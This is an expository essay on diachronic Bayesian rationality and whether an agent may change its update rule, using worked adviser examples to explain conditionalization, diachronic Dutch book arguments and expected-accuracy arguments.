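# Diachronic Rationality and Whether an Agent May Change Its Update Rule

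## What an update rule is and what it means to change one

Diachronic rationality concerns how an agent's beliefs and choices at one time should fit with those at another. Most formal work on it is in Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how degrees of belief should respond to evidence. Bayesians call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. They usually hold two norms, one for how credences should fit together at a single time and one for how they should change when the agent learns something. The second norm takes the form of an update rule, a function from what the agent might learn to the credences it would then adopt. The standard rule is conditionalization, and philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether an agent may switch to a different rule.

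### Credences and the one-time Dutch book

An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before a given piece of evidence arrives. A prior is relative to that evidence, so the credences that result from Monday's evidence are the prior for Tuesday's.

Most Bayesians hold that an agent's credences at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. These require that no credence is below 0, that a tautology such as "it will rain or it will not" has credence 1, and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

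The best-known argument for the axioms uses bets. Suppose an agent with credence 0.75 in A will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and its other credences set its prices in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which break the axioms because they add up to more than 1. This agent will buy a ticket on A for $75 and a ticket on not-A for $30. It spends $105 in total and exactly one ticket pays $100, so it loses $5 whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which the agent would accept individually but which together guarantee a loss. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, which is roughly that nobody can make a Dutch book from finitely many bets against an agent whose credences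 obey the axioms.

How much this establishes is less clear. An agent can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the other side of the same two tickets would give the agent a sure $5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might gladly take either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. The reading that best withstands these objections treats the loss as a symptom of a faulty valuation. On this reading, the agent is wrong to value at $105 something certain to be worth $100, even if no bookmaker exploits the mistake. This still assumes that credences feed into the valuation of bets in the standard way.

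### Conditionalization, with an example

An agent's conditional credence in H given E is its credence in H on the supposition that E is true. When P(E) is above 0, the usual formula is

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Before learning anything, the agent has a conditional credence in H given E, written P(H given E). Under conditionalization, if the agent then learns exactly E, its new credence in H should equal that conditional credence.

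Suppose an adviser writes reports for a client and is unsure whether the client prefers candour (V) or comfort (not-V). Her credence in V is 0.5. She sends a frank report and waits to see whether the client complains (E). She thinks a client who prefers candour would complain with probability 0.2, and one who prefers comfort with probability 0.6. Multiplying these probabilities, and the corresponding probabilities of no complaint (0.8 and 0.4), by 0.5 gives her credence in each of the four combinations.

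| | Complaint (E) | No complaint (not-E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers candour (V) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Prefers comfort (not-V) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

So P(E) = 0.4. Her conditional credence P(V given E) is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, and P(V given not-E) is 0.40/0.60, or 2/3.

Now the client complains. Under conditionalization, the adviser sets the "no complaint" column to zero and multiplies what remains by a common factor (here 2.5) so that it sums to 1. She ends with 0.25 in V and 0.75 in not-V. Within the complaint column, comfort is still three times as probable as candour. Keeping that ratio is intuitive because a complaint is compatible with both possibilities, so the truth of E alone gives no reason to rescale one more than the other. The 0.10 and the 0.30 already reflect whatever a complaint indicates about the client.

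Conditionalization is distinct from Bayes' theorem, the formula that calculates P(V given E) from P(E given V) and P(V), though the two are easy to confuse. As *Conditionalization*, an entry for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, points out, the theorem follows from the definition of conditional credence. Anyone with the credences in the table has a conditional credence of 0.25 today. Conditionalization adds the disputed requirement that her unconditional credence be 0.25 tomorrow if a complaint comes.

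An agent that conditionalizes changes its beliefs all the time. The adviser's credence in V drops from 0.5 to 0.25 after one complaint, and would drop to 0.1 after a second if complaints are equally probable each time and independent of each other given the client's preference. But P(V given E) is 0.25 both before and after the complaint. *Conditionalization* calls the requirement that such conditional credences stay the same through an update the "Rigidity Principle". However much the agent learns, these conditional credences and the evidence together determine its later opinions, including its opinions about evidence. The adviser might come to think that complaints are a poor guide to what clients want, but to get there by conditionalizing, she must already have had credences about how good a guide they are and about what would count for or against it.

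### A rule, a single update and a plan

A second adviser starts with exactly the credences in the table. His credence now that the client likes candour, on the supposition of a complaint, is therefore 0.25, the same as the first adviser's. But he plans to discount complaints and to move only to 0.4 in V if one comes. If none comes, he will go to 2/3, as she would.

The two advisers follow different rules, but one observed update would not be enough to tell the rules apart. An agent that goes from 0.5 to 0.4 after a complaint may have followed the second adviser's rule, or may have tried to conditionalize and miscalculated. The difference shows up in later updates. Suppose the first adviser lands on 0.4 by mistake and then receives a second complaint. If she conditionalizes from 0.4, she gets about 0.18, whereas without the mistake she would now be at 0.1.

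Intuitively, the adviser should move to 0.1. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham argues that conditionalization does not give this answer on any of the usual readings. If the rule applies afresh to each new piece of evidence, she should move to 0.18, which preserves her error. If it applies to every stretch of time, she should have both 0.18 (counting from the slip) and 0.1 (counting from the start), which is impossible. A weaker reading forbids only the combination of certain earlier credences, certain evidence and the wrong later credences. She could have complied by never slipping, but this does not tell her what credence to adopt now. One repair is to have the rule set her credences by conditionalizing a fixed starting function, which Meacham calls an ur-prior, on all the evidence she has at the time. She then moves to 0.1. The latest complaint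 alone does not explain this change, but she has kept the same rule throughout.

An agent may also fail to follow its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology distinguishes a norm on acts, under which credences must change by conditionalization, from a norm on plans, under which an agent that has a plan for learning E must plan to conditionalize on E. Bayesians who accept only the norm on plans, including Bas van Fraassen, often add that an agent need not have a plan for any particular piece of evidence. According to the same entry, the major arguments for conditionalization support the norm on plans. They leave open whether an agent that planned to conditionalize must then do so, so the question of whether an agent may change its rule covers two situations. The first adviser might adopt the discounting plan today, before any complaint, or she might keep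 her plan until she receives the complaint and then move to 0.4 anyway.

The best plan to make can differ from the best plan to follow, a distinction due to Miriam Schoenfield. Suppose the first adviser knows that she overreacts to bad news. She might aim at 0.4, expecting to land near 0.25, much as someone who always runs half an hour late plans to leave at ten to be out by half past. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, goes further and argues that conditionalization is a bad plan, though a good disposition to have. People judge a plan by how it turns out when someone carries it out, which requires not only that E is true but also that the agent learns E and adopts the new belief. In one of her cases, a pet buyer choosing between a red and a spotted salamander will match her choice to whatever you believe. A plan to become certain of "red" therefore turns out perfectly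 accurate, while a plan to stay at 0.5 does worse, although 0.5 looks like the rational response.

Her point depends on cases in which learning or believing something is evidence about the matter. The adviser's case is simpler, as long as the adviser hears of every complaint and her opinion doesn't affect the client's tastes. Under those two assumptions, "plan" can stand for whatever the agent has decided in advance about how to respond.

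### Three changes that go by one name

According to Isaac Levi, an inquirer's state of belief consists of a body of full beliefs, which the inquirer takes for certain, and a "confirmational commitment", a function that specifies which credences go with which body of full beliefs. Levi thinks the commitment is needed because the evidence cannot in general fix an agent's credences by itself. Ordinary learning changes the full beliefs but not the commitment. A change of rule, in his terms, is a change of commitment. Philosophers and ordinary speakers, however, use "changing the rule" for at least three things.

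*Changing the prior or its conditional credences.* Suppose the first adviser decides that clients who prefer comfort complain with probability 0.3, where she used to think 0.6. Her P(V given E) becomes 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. It would also become 0.4 if she left the complaint rates alone and raised her prior in V to 2/3. Either way she can go on conditionalizing and will respond to a complaint just as the second adviser does. If she reached the new figures by conditionalizing on evidence, such as a survey of other clients, she has not changed her rule. If she woke up with them, whether she has departed from conditionalization depends on how one reads it. Taken literally, it does not cover a night in which she learns nothing. Most Bayesians treat that night as the limiting case of learning a tautology, and conditionalizing on a tautology would have left her credences unchanged.

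The second adviser changes the function from evidence to credences. He leaves every number in the table as it was, including the 0.25, but his new rule assigns a credence of 0.4 on the same evidence. Nothing he believes about clients or complaints explains this change.

An agent can come to consider a new possibility, which philosophers call awareness growth. For example, the client may want candour in private and comfort in front of the board. Neither adviser has thought of this, so the table has no row for it. Conditionalizing can't add one, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities that already have some. What should happen to the old credences after awareness growth is a separate question.

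An objection to one of these changes may not apply to the others. The second adviser looks suspicious because he accepts 0.25 today but plans for 0.4. An adviser who has come to believe that comfort-loving clients seldom complain has no such mismatch, because her present conditional credence is also 0.4. One can separately question where her new belief came from.

### The question and four answers

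May the first adviser adopt the second adviser's rule? She has the table, and under her current rule she would move to 0.25. Nothing has happened except that she now proposes to move to 0.4.

One answer is that rationality forbids the change, because a plan to depart from conditionalization exposes the adviser to a sure loss through bets made at different times and looks inferior by her current credences. Another is that rationality permits it. Levi, in *Probability logic, logical probability, and inductive support* (2010), holds that credences should follow the inquirer's confirmational commitment unless the inquirer has good reason to modify it. Defenders of time-slice rationality, such as Brian Hedden, reply that no basic norm links the adviser's credences at different times, so she need only ask which credences her total evidence supports now. Schwarz disagrees in *Dynamic Rationality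 and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), arguing that norms on how belief changes are compelling enough to override the old maxim that belief should be proportionate to the evidence. The remaining answer is that rationality sometimes requires a change, most plausibly when the adviser discovers that her table left out a possibility she should have considered.

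## The case against changing: a guaranteed betting loss

A diachronic Dutch book is a Dutch book in which the bookie offers the bets at different times. David Lewis used one to argue for conditionalization. Lewis (2010) says in *Why conditionalize?* that he wrote the argument as a course handout in 1972 and gave it to Paul Teller, who published it the next year with full credit.

### The book against the second adviser

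The second adviser's present credence that the client prefers candour (V), given a complaint (E), is 0.25, but he plans to hold 0.4 if a complaint comes. A bookie who knows this offers him three deals, each at the adviser's own price:

- Today the adviser sells, for $25, a conditional bet that pays $100 if V is true. The bet lapses, and he returns the $25, if no complaint comes.
- Today he also pays $6 for a side bet that returns $15 if a complaint comes.
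- If a complaint comes, he pays $40 for a plain bet that pays $100 if V is true.

He will pay $6 for the side bet because his credence in a complaint is 0.4, and 0.4 × $15 = $6. The $25 price of the conditional bet also follows from his present credences. That bet has the same payoffs as two ordinary tickets, one paying $100 if V and E are both true and one paying $25 if no complaint comes. His credences in those outcomes are 0.10 and 0.60, so he values the tickets at $10 and $15, or $25 together.

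| | Complaint, V true | Complaint, V false | No complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, sold for $25 | −$75 | +$25 | $0 |
| Side bet, bought for $6 | +$9 | +$9 | −$6 |
| Plain bet, bought for $40 | +$60 | −$40 | no bet |
| Total | −$6 | −$6 | −$6 |

After a complaint, the adviser buys back for $40 what he sold for $25, so he loses $15 whether or not V is true. The side bet turns that possible loss of $15 into a certain loss of $6.

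*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the general method. Suppose a rule assigns credence q to H after E, while the agent's present P(H given E) is p. Let δ be the gap between p and q. If q is higher than p, the bookie buys the conditional bet at p and sells the plain bet at q. If q is lower, he sells the conditional bet at p and buys the plain bet at q. Either way, the agent also pays δ × P(E) for a side bet that returns δ if E is true. For each $1 at stake, the agent loses δ × P(E) whatever happens. The adviser loses 0.15 × 0.4, or $0.06. The loss per dollar is small if the rule departs only slightly from conditionalization or if E is improbable, but it is certain as long as P(E) is above 0.

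Skyrms also proved a converse in 1987, that nobody can make such a book against an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the probability axioms. The first adviser will pay $25 for a bet on V after a complaint, and will also pay $25 today for the conditional bet, which has the same net result. A bookie therefore gains nothing by waiting. He could have placed an equivalent set of bets today, and Lehman and Kemeny's theorem rules out a guaranteed loss from those.

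### What the bookie has to know

The two theorems single out conditionalization only in a particular setting. The agent posts prices today, and tomorrow she makes one observation from a known, finite list. Exactly one item on the list must occur, and she gives each a positive credence. The day after that, she posts new prices according to a rule that she fixed in advance and that, in Skyrms's version, is public knowledge.

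The bookie needs to know the rule because it is easy to find bets that turn out, in hindsight, to guarantee a loss. Suppose the first adviser buys a $100 ticket on V today for $50. A complaint comes, her credence in V falls to 0.25, and she buys a $100 ticket on not-V for $75. She has paid $125 for two tickets that will together pay exactly $100, even though she conditionalized correctly. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow uses a similar case to explain why the argument needs a betting strategy that works whatever the agent learns. If no complaint had come, the ticket on not-V would have cost her about $33 and she would have made about $17 overall, so a bookie who knew no more than she did could not have been sure that the two bets would lose her money.

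In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2016) argues that a bookie can guarantee a loss for an agent who does not conditionalize, even if the bookie can be wrong about the agent's later credences. He argues that van Fraassen's parallel Dutch book for Reflection, the principle of deferring to one's later credences, does not work if the bookie can be wrong about them.

### Planned and unplanned changes

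Suppose the first adviser plans to conditionalize on any complaint that arrives this week, then adopt the second adviser's rule on Monday. The bookie can treat this plan as a single rule that sets her credence to 0.25 after a complaint this week and to 0.4 after a complaint next week. If the timing of a complaint reveals nothing about the client, her present conditional credence is 0.25 for either week. The bookie can therefore offer her a conditional bet that lapses unless a complaint comes next week. The book applies to a change planned in advance because the change is part of the agent's overall rule.

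Leaving the decision to chance doesn't protect her if the bookie can see the result. Suppose she will toss a coin in public and discount complaints only if it lands heads. Her credence that she will get both heads and a complaint is 0.2, and the coin toss is independent of the client's tastes. The bookie can then guarantee that she loses $3 by using a conditional bet that is called off unless she gets both.

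Suppose her present credence conditional on a particular survey result is 0.4, and she plans to hold 0.4 only if she gets that result. She is then still conditionalizing, so by the converse theorem she does not face a guaranteed loss.

Suppose she has planned only to conditionalize, but a complaint comes and she moves to 0.4 anyway. To profit, the bookie would have had to buy the conditional bet from her for $25 before the complaint. But if she had dropped to 0.1 instead, he could have recovered only $10 by selling her the plain bet, and would have lost $15. Since nobody knew which way she would move, or whether she would move at all, he had no safe strategy. The theorem therefore gives no reason to condemn an unplanned change. This fits how *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the result, as a theorem about "Plan Conditionalization" that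 concerns a present credence function paired with an updating rule. Skyrms also writes that Lewis's proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule", and he sides with Levi against the view that conditionalizing is the only legitimate way to change one's credences.

Avoiding a guaranteed loss is at most one mark of a good way to respond to evidence. Gallow notes that an agent disposed to pick new credences at random also avoids one, and nobody would recommend doing that. Avoiding the loss therefore does not justify unplanned change.

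### Two advisers, or one adviser twice

David Christensen, in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), asked why a loss spread over time should count as irrational. A bookie can also guarantee a profit from two people who disagree. After a complaint, the first adviser will sell a bet on V for $25 and the second will buy one for $40, so a bookie who deals with both makes $15 at their joint expense, whatever the client prefers. No one concludes that either adviser is irrational or that they have a duty to agree. If they shared a bank account, they would have a practical reason to coordinate, but neither one's opinion about the client would be less reasonable. On Christensen's view, the same may be true of one adviser today and next week. A bookie can profit from the disagreement between the adviser's two opinions, but it doesn't follow that either opinion is defective.

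Skyrms thinks this kind of scepticism comes from looking only at the credences an agent has on two dates, whereas the theorem concerns a strategy the agent already has on the earlier date. This point has some force in the case of the second adviser. Today he both accepts a price of $25 for a bet on V conditional on a complaint and endorses a plan on which he would pay $40 for what amounts to the same bet. Because he holds both attitudes at once, he seems much more like the agent who paid $105 for two tickets certain to pay $100 than like two colleagues who disagree.

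Christensen's question still matters when the agent predicts a change without endorsing it. A bookie needs to know how she will respond, but he profits whether or not she approves. Suppose the first adviser knows that she will panic at a complaint and lower her credence in V to 0.1. A bookie can then guarantee her a loss, yet her prediction may be reasonable, and she would make matters worse by lowering her present P(V given E) to match. Skyrms gives the similar case of Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail towards them. Ulysses could make his later belief agree with conditionalization by becoming certain now that sailing is safe if he hears the song. Skyrms denies that Ulysses must do this to be rational. So exposure to a guaranteed loss does not by itself show that an agent's present credences are irrational. The case against the second adviser is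 stronger because he has chosen the response that causes the loss.

### An agent that looks ahead

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, develops Levi's objection that an agent who sees the loss coming will refuse to bet. The second adviser knows his own plan and knows that the bookie will return after a complaint. The adviser will lose $6 for certain if he accepts today's deals. Maher reasons that he loses nothing by declining them, so he declines.

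The adviser can refuse the bets and still have the credences he reports. Maher compares this to a bet on rain. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain may turn down an even-money bet because he will owe tax on any winnings and cannot deduct any losses. The tax makes the bet worse for him than its stated odds, and the bookie's later offer likewise makes today's bets worse for the adviser. If the adviser isn't sure the bookie will return, he might sensibly take a slightly favourable bet today, but he would then be risking a loss rather than accepting a certain one.

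Skyrms replies that Maher has assumed, without justification, that the bookie will stop offering bets if the adviser declines today's deals. The bookie's strategy includes an offer to sell the plain bet for $40 if a complaint comes, whatever happened earlier. The adviser will accept that offer, because by then he will think it fair. By his present credences, a bet on V after a complaint is worth only $25. Declining today's deals therefore leaves him with a 0.4 chance of making a purchase on which he expects to lose $15, which is an expected loss of $6. Accepting them loses him the same amount for certain. If the bookie also pays him a small sum for every transaction, accepting becomes the better option because it involves more transactions, so the adviser prefers the certain loss even though he foresees it.

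The bookie's offer is also sincere. Suppose he began with the same credences as the adviser and has conditionalized. After a complaint he values the plain bet at $25, so he will gladly sell it for $40 whether or not the earlier deals went through.

This reply works, but it changes the rule's fault from a guaranteed loss to an expected one. An adviser who declines today's deals still makes $60 on the plain bet if the client does prefer candour. But by his present credences, he faces an expected loss as long as someone is there to sell him the bet. The problem also arises without a bookie, because an adviser deciding after a complaint whether to send another frank report will use a credence of 0.4, when he now thinks he should use 0.25.

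Maher and Skyrms agree that an expected loss can be worth bearing. In one of Maher's examples, you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. Your credence in heads is 0.5, so you would not bet. Your friend Persi offers to tell you the result. You think there is a 90 percent chance that he knows it, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. Conditionalization would give you a credence of only 0.9 in what he says, so you will violate it if you talk to him. You should talk to him anyway, because your expected gain is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or $0.70, and otherwise you gain nothing.

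It would be better still to hear Persi out and stop at 0.9, but that option is not available. More generally, Maher proves that if two courses of action teach you the same things about the world, and differ in value only through the later choices they lead to, then one on which you conditionalize has at least as high an expected utility as one on which you do not. The proof also requires that neither course influences the facts at issue or is evidence about things it does not cause. An agent may therefore have reason to adopt a different rule when it must do so to get useful information or some other reward, but it has no reason of this kind to adopt one merely to use evidence it would have had anyway.

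### When the possible evidence overlaps

The book against the second adviser relies on his learning either that there was a complaint or that there was none. Gallow shows that a bookie may be able to make a book against an agent who conditionalizes if the things the agent might learn can be true together.

In his example, people enter a room to examine an object. They know that it is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Suppose each of them has credence 1/3 in each possibility. Alice knows that she will learn the colour, and Carol knows that she will learn the shape. Ben knows only that he will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere.

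The things Alice might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and the same is true for Carol, so the usual argument applies to both. To avoid a Dutch book, Alice must raise her credence in a green sphere to 1/2 if she learns "green", and Carol must do the same if she learns "sphere". Ben has the same prior credences. If the right response depends only on an agent's prior and the evidence it receives, he too must move to 1/2, whether he learns "green" or "sphere". But then his credence in a green sphere is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can buy a $100 ticket on a green sphere from him beforehand for about $33 and sell it back to him afterwards for $50.

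Gallow concludes that if rational agents are immune to such books, the rational response to evidence cannot depend only on the agent's priors and that evidence. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually understand it, assumes that it does depend only on these. The betting argument assumes that rational agents are immune, so it already includes the view that what "green" supports depends on what else the agent might have learned.

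One response is that Ben learns both "green" and that "green" is what he learned. Hild and Schoenfield recommend that he conditionalize on both facts. If a green sphere would have led him to learn its colour or its shape with equal probability, his credence then stays at 1/3, and the bookie has nothing to exploit. Lewis similarly took the possible evidence to describe the agent's whole course of experience in full detail. Gallow objects that people seldom learn so much. Someone who looks at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning how many stars are in view, and it would be irrational for her to become certain of a number she had not counted. People can also be unsure exactly how much a brief glance has told them.

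The advisers face this problem too if some complaints never reach them. Suppose the first adviser moves to 0.25 when she hears a complaint but stays at 0.5 when she hears nothing, because she treats silence as no evidence. A bookie can sell her a ticket on V for $50 today, then buy it back for $25 if she hears a complaint and for $50 if she does not. She may lose $25 and can never gain. She can avoid this by counting silence as evidence, since hearing nothing makes it somewhat more probable that the client was content. An agent that means to conditionalize can thus still expose itself to a loss by misjudging what it might have learned.

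### Certainty that turns out to be mistaken

Lewis also assumed that the agent becomes certain only of true propositions. *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2016) argues that philosophy and science are better served by a version of the rule that also covers agents who become certain of false ones. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2022) proves a Dutch book theorem for that version.

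Even if the second adviser might misread a message, a bookie can guarantee a profit by exploiting his certainty. The adviser might become certain of a complaint that nobody made, or miss one that the client did make. If he becomes certain that there was a complaint, the bookie sells him, for $40, a bet on V that lapses if there was in fact no complaint. He pays the full $40 because he is sure the bet won't lapse. If he is wrong, both bets on V lapse and he loses the $6 he paid for the side bet. If he instead becomes certain that there was no complaint, the bookie asks him to promise, for nothing, to pay $50 if there was one. He agrees because he is sure he won't have to pay. If he is right, he loses his $6, and if he is wrong, he loses at least $16. The first adviser would make the same promise, but she loses on it only if she is mistaken, so the bookie has no guaranteed profit from her.

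Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, derives Rescorla's result from a more general Dutch book argument that applies to many other kinds of updating. Rescorla, in *Non-factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, proves a Dutch book theorem and its converse for evidence with a prior credence of 0, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity, again without assuming that the evidence is true.

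The improved theorem removes the objection that the betting argument covers only agents who are never wrong about their evidence. It still assumes an agent with a deterministic rule and a list of mutually exclusive things it might come to believe, so it does not cover unplanned changes or answer Gallow. Rescorla finds Skyrms's reply to Maher and Levi convincing, but Christensen's question remains unaddressed. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla distinguishes the mathematical theorems from the philosophical arguments that people build on them. A guaranteed loss is a practical defect, and it takes a further argument to show that the beliefs behind it are defective as beliefs. Accuracy arguments try to avoid that step by leaving out bets.

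## The case against changing: a coherent rule recommends itself

A second argument for conditionalization is based on how close credences are to the truth, not on bets. An agent can use its present credences to estimate how accurate its later credences would be under each plan for responding to evidence. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, under certain assumptions, conditionalization always has the highest expected accuracy.

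### The expected error of a plan

The usual measure is squared error, also called the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the agent's credence in a proposition and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.4 that the client prefers candour (V) has an error of 0.36 if V is true and 0.16 if V is false.

The first adviser doesn't know which error she will make, but she can estimate it. Her credence in V, on the supposition of a complaint, is 0.25. If she plans to hold some credence x in V after a complaint, her expected error in that case is

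0.25 × (1 − x)² + 0.75 × x².

This is 0.1875 when x is 0.25 and 0.21 when x is 0.4. It equals 0.1875 + (x − 0.25)², so no value of x does better than 0.25. The table compares her plan with the second adviser's and with a plan to ignore the evidence.

| Plan | Expected error after a complaint | Expected error after no complaint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize (0.25 or 2/3) | 0.1875 | 0.2222 | 0.2083 |
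| Discount complaints (0.4 or 2/3) | 0.2100 | 0.2222 | 0.2173 |
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Discounting complaints adds 0.0225 to the adviser's expected inaccuracy if a complaint comes, which has probability 0.4, so the plan adds 0.009 overall. The increase is small, and discounting is still much better than ignoring the client. But the second adviser has the same credences as the first, so he must accept the same estimates. He expects his plan to leave him further from the truth than another plan he could adopt just as easily.

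The general proof needs a measure of accuracy that is "strictly proper". Carr (2019) explains in *A modesty proposal* that this means anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set of credences. Squared error has this property, but plain distance from the truth does not. Someone with credence 0.25 in V expects that credence to be 0.375 from the truth, but expects a credence of 0 to be only 0.25 from it. An adviser who wanted to minimise plain distance would therefore become certain that the client prefers comfort.

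Under strict propriety, an agent expects its present credences to be more accurate than any other fixed credences. It can still have reason to learn, because a plan can assign different credences in different circumstances. The adviser can therefore expect a plan to do better than a fixed credence of 0.5. The best plan would be to become certain of V if V is true and certain of not-V otherwise, but she can't carry that out without already knowing the client's tastes. Greaves and Wallace therefore consider only plans on which the agent's new credences depend on what it learns. They also assume that the things it might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

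The proof then writes the agent's expected error as a sum with one term for each possible piece of evidence E. Each term is P(E) multiplied by the error the agent expects supposing E. By strict propriety, the agent's present credences conditional on E make that error as small as possible. A conditionalizer adopts these credences when it learns E, so it minimises every term and therefore the total.

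Peter Brown gave a practical version of the argument in 1976. Suppose sending a second frank report would earn an adviser $200 if the client prefers candour and lose $100 if not. Sending it is worthwhile only if the adviser's credence in V is above 1/3. After a complaint, the first adviser would hold the report back and the second would send it. By the credences both advisers have today, sending it after a complaint has an expected value of 0.25 × $200 − 0.75 × $100, or −$25. A complaint has probability 0.4, so the second adviser's plan costs him $10 in expectation.

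After each piece of evidence, an agent who conditionalizes will choose an act that it would also have judged best, given that evidence, by its earlier credences. This is why, under the conditions of Maher's theorem, no other plan can do better. Brown's argument doesn't require a measure of accuracy, but it allows another rule to do equally well. If sending the report had been worthwhile only above a credence of 0.5, both advisers would have held it back, and the discounting rule would have done just as well as conditionalization. Under a strictly proper measure of accuracy, any rule that departs from conditionalization has lower expected accuracy, as long as the evidence that triggers the departure has a positive probability.

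### Immodest methods

An agent might want to change its rule because it thinks another rule is more accurate. Lewis points out in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) that the agent needs some way of forming beliefs to make that judgement. He defines an inductive method as a function that assigns a credence to each hypothesis for each body of evidence, so a method covers both a prior and a way of updating it. Different methods may give different estimates of which method is most accurate. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines along with toasters and cars. To use the rankings to choose a magazine, a reader would already need to know which magazine's rankings to use.

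Lewis calls a method immodest if someone using it would estimate that it is at least as accurate as every rival. He thinks it would be unreasonable to trust any other kind. If *Consumer Bulletin* rated itself unacceptable and *Consumer Reports* a best buy, nobody could go on trusting *Consumer Bulletin* completely. Similarly, someone who uses a method that is not immodest will estimate that some rival is more accurate. If she trusts that estimate and wants to be accurate, she has reason to switch to the rival, and to switch again if the rival isn't immodest either. Immodesty is therefore, in Lewis's words, "a necessary condition for stable trust".

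Under a strictly proper accuracy measure, any agent that starts with coherent credences and conditionalizes has an immodest method. When the first adviser compares plans using her own credences, her plan comes out best. The same will be true after she learns more and compares plans using her new credences. As long as the conditions of the proof hold, she will never have a reason based on expected accuracy to give up conditionalization.

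The second adviser does have a reason to change his rule, because his own credences favour the first adviser's plan over his. The argument therefore implies that an agent who conditionalizes must not stop, and that agents who follow other rules should switch to conditionalization. It does not support a general duty to keep whatever rule one has.

The argument also gives an agent no reason to undo a change it has already made. Suppose the second adviser has heard a complaint and now has credence 0.4 in V. By his new credences, the expected error is 0.24 if he keeps 0.4 and 0.2625 if he returns to 0.25, so he has no reason of this kind to go back. He should conditionalize from his current credences, so the effect of the discount will persist.

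The same gap affects an adviser who planned to conditionalize but then moves to 0.4. Greaves and Wallace show which plan she should have preferred beforehand, but once she has moved, she is satisfied with 0.4. Carr replies to this objection on behalf of those who want to derive every norm of belief from the pursuit of accuracy. Update plans are the only part of their theory that takes account of evidence, so if those plans don't constrain later beliefs, the theory can't explain why an agent should respond to evidence at all. Defenders of the theory therefore have a strong motive for saying that the plan binds, but Carr's reply doesn't show that it does.

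### Badly wrong priors also pass

Lewis did not think immodesty was enough to make a method trustworthy, because, he writes, it is "too easy to come by". He borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who sees the answer "Yes" when she looks into her ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable.

Lewis gives a more technical example from a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap, which predict from the frequencies in an observed sample after adding some imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible outcomes. With two imaginary observations, someone who has met one client, who complained, would have credence 2/3 that the next client will complain. With none, she would be certain of it. Lewis shows that this last method can be immodest on such evidence, because someone who is certain that all clients are like the one she has met expects to make no errors about them. He still calls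 the method "extremely unreasonable" and says that immodest methods must compete with each other on other grounds.

So the accuracy argument does little to constrain an agent's prior. An adviser who starts out almost certain that every client wants comfort, and who treats complaints and praise as equally good evidence of this, meets the argument's requirements if her credences are coherent and she conditionalizes. She will also expect more sensible advisers to be less accurate than she is.

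An agent that likes the results of another rule can get them by changing its prior instead of its rule. Pettigrew (2020) gives a general recipe in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*. The agent chooses a credence for each possible piece of evidence, then divides it among the hypotheses in the proportions that the other rule would give after that evidence. If the second adviser keeps his credence of 0.4 in a complaint, the recipe gives this table.

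| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers candour (V) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Prefers comfort (not-V) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

By conditionalizing on this prior, he would move to 0.4 after a complaint and 2/3 otherwise, as he always wanted. He would also escape the sure loss from the previous section. But he would have to believe that candour-loving clients complain about 29 percent of the time and comfort-loving clients about 55 percent, instead of the 20 and 60 percent he believed before. If he knows from good records that the old rates are correct, he can't reasonably believe the new ones. No other credence in a complaint would recover both of the old rates.

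Pettigrew makes the same objection to a rule defended by Igor Douven, which adds a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Suppose an urn is equally likely to hold two violet balls and one green or two green and one violet. After someone draws a violet ball, conditionalization gives a credence of 2/3 that most of the balls are violet. With a bonus of 1/6, Douven's rule gives 3/4. To get that result by conditionalizing, and to treat the two colours alike, one would have to believe that an urn with two violet balls out of three yields a violet ball three times in four. That conflicts with Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that credences should match known chances. The objection is good when the chances are known, but it does not apply to an adviser who has no records and starts with the second table.

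### When the agent cannot tell what it has learned

The proof by Greaves and Wallace assumes that no two things an agent might learn can both be true. Gallow's green sphere example, in the previous section, showed how the betting argument changes without that assumption. The accuracy argument changes too, and in some cases it counts against conditionalization.

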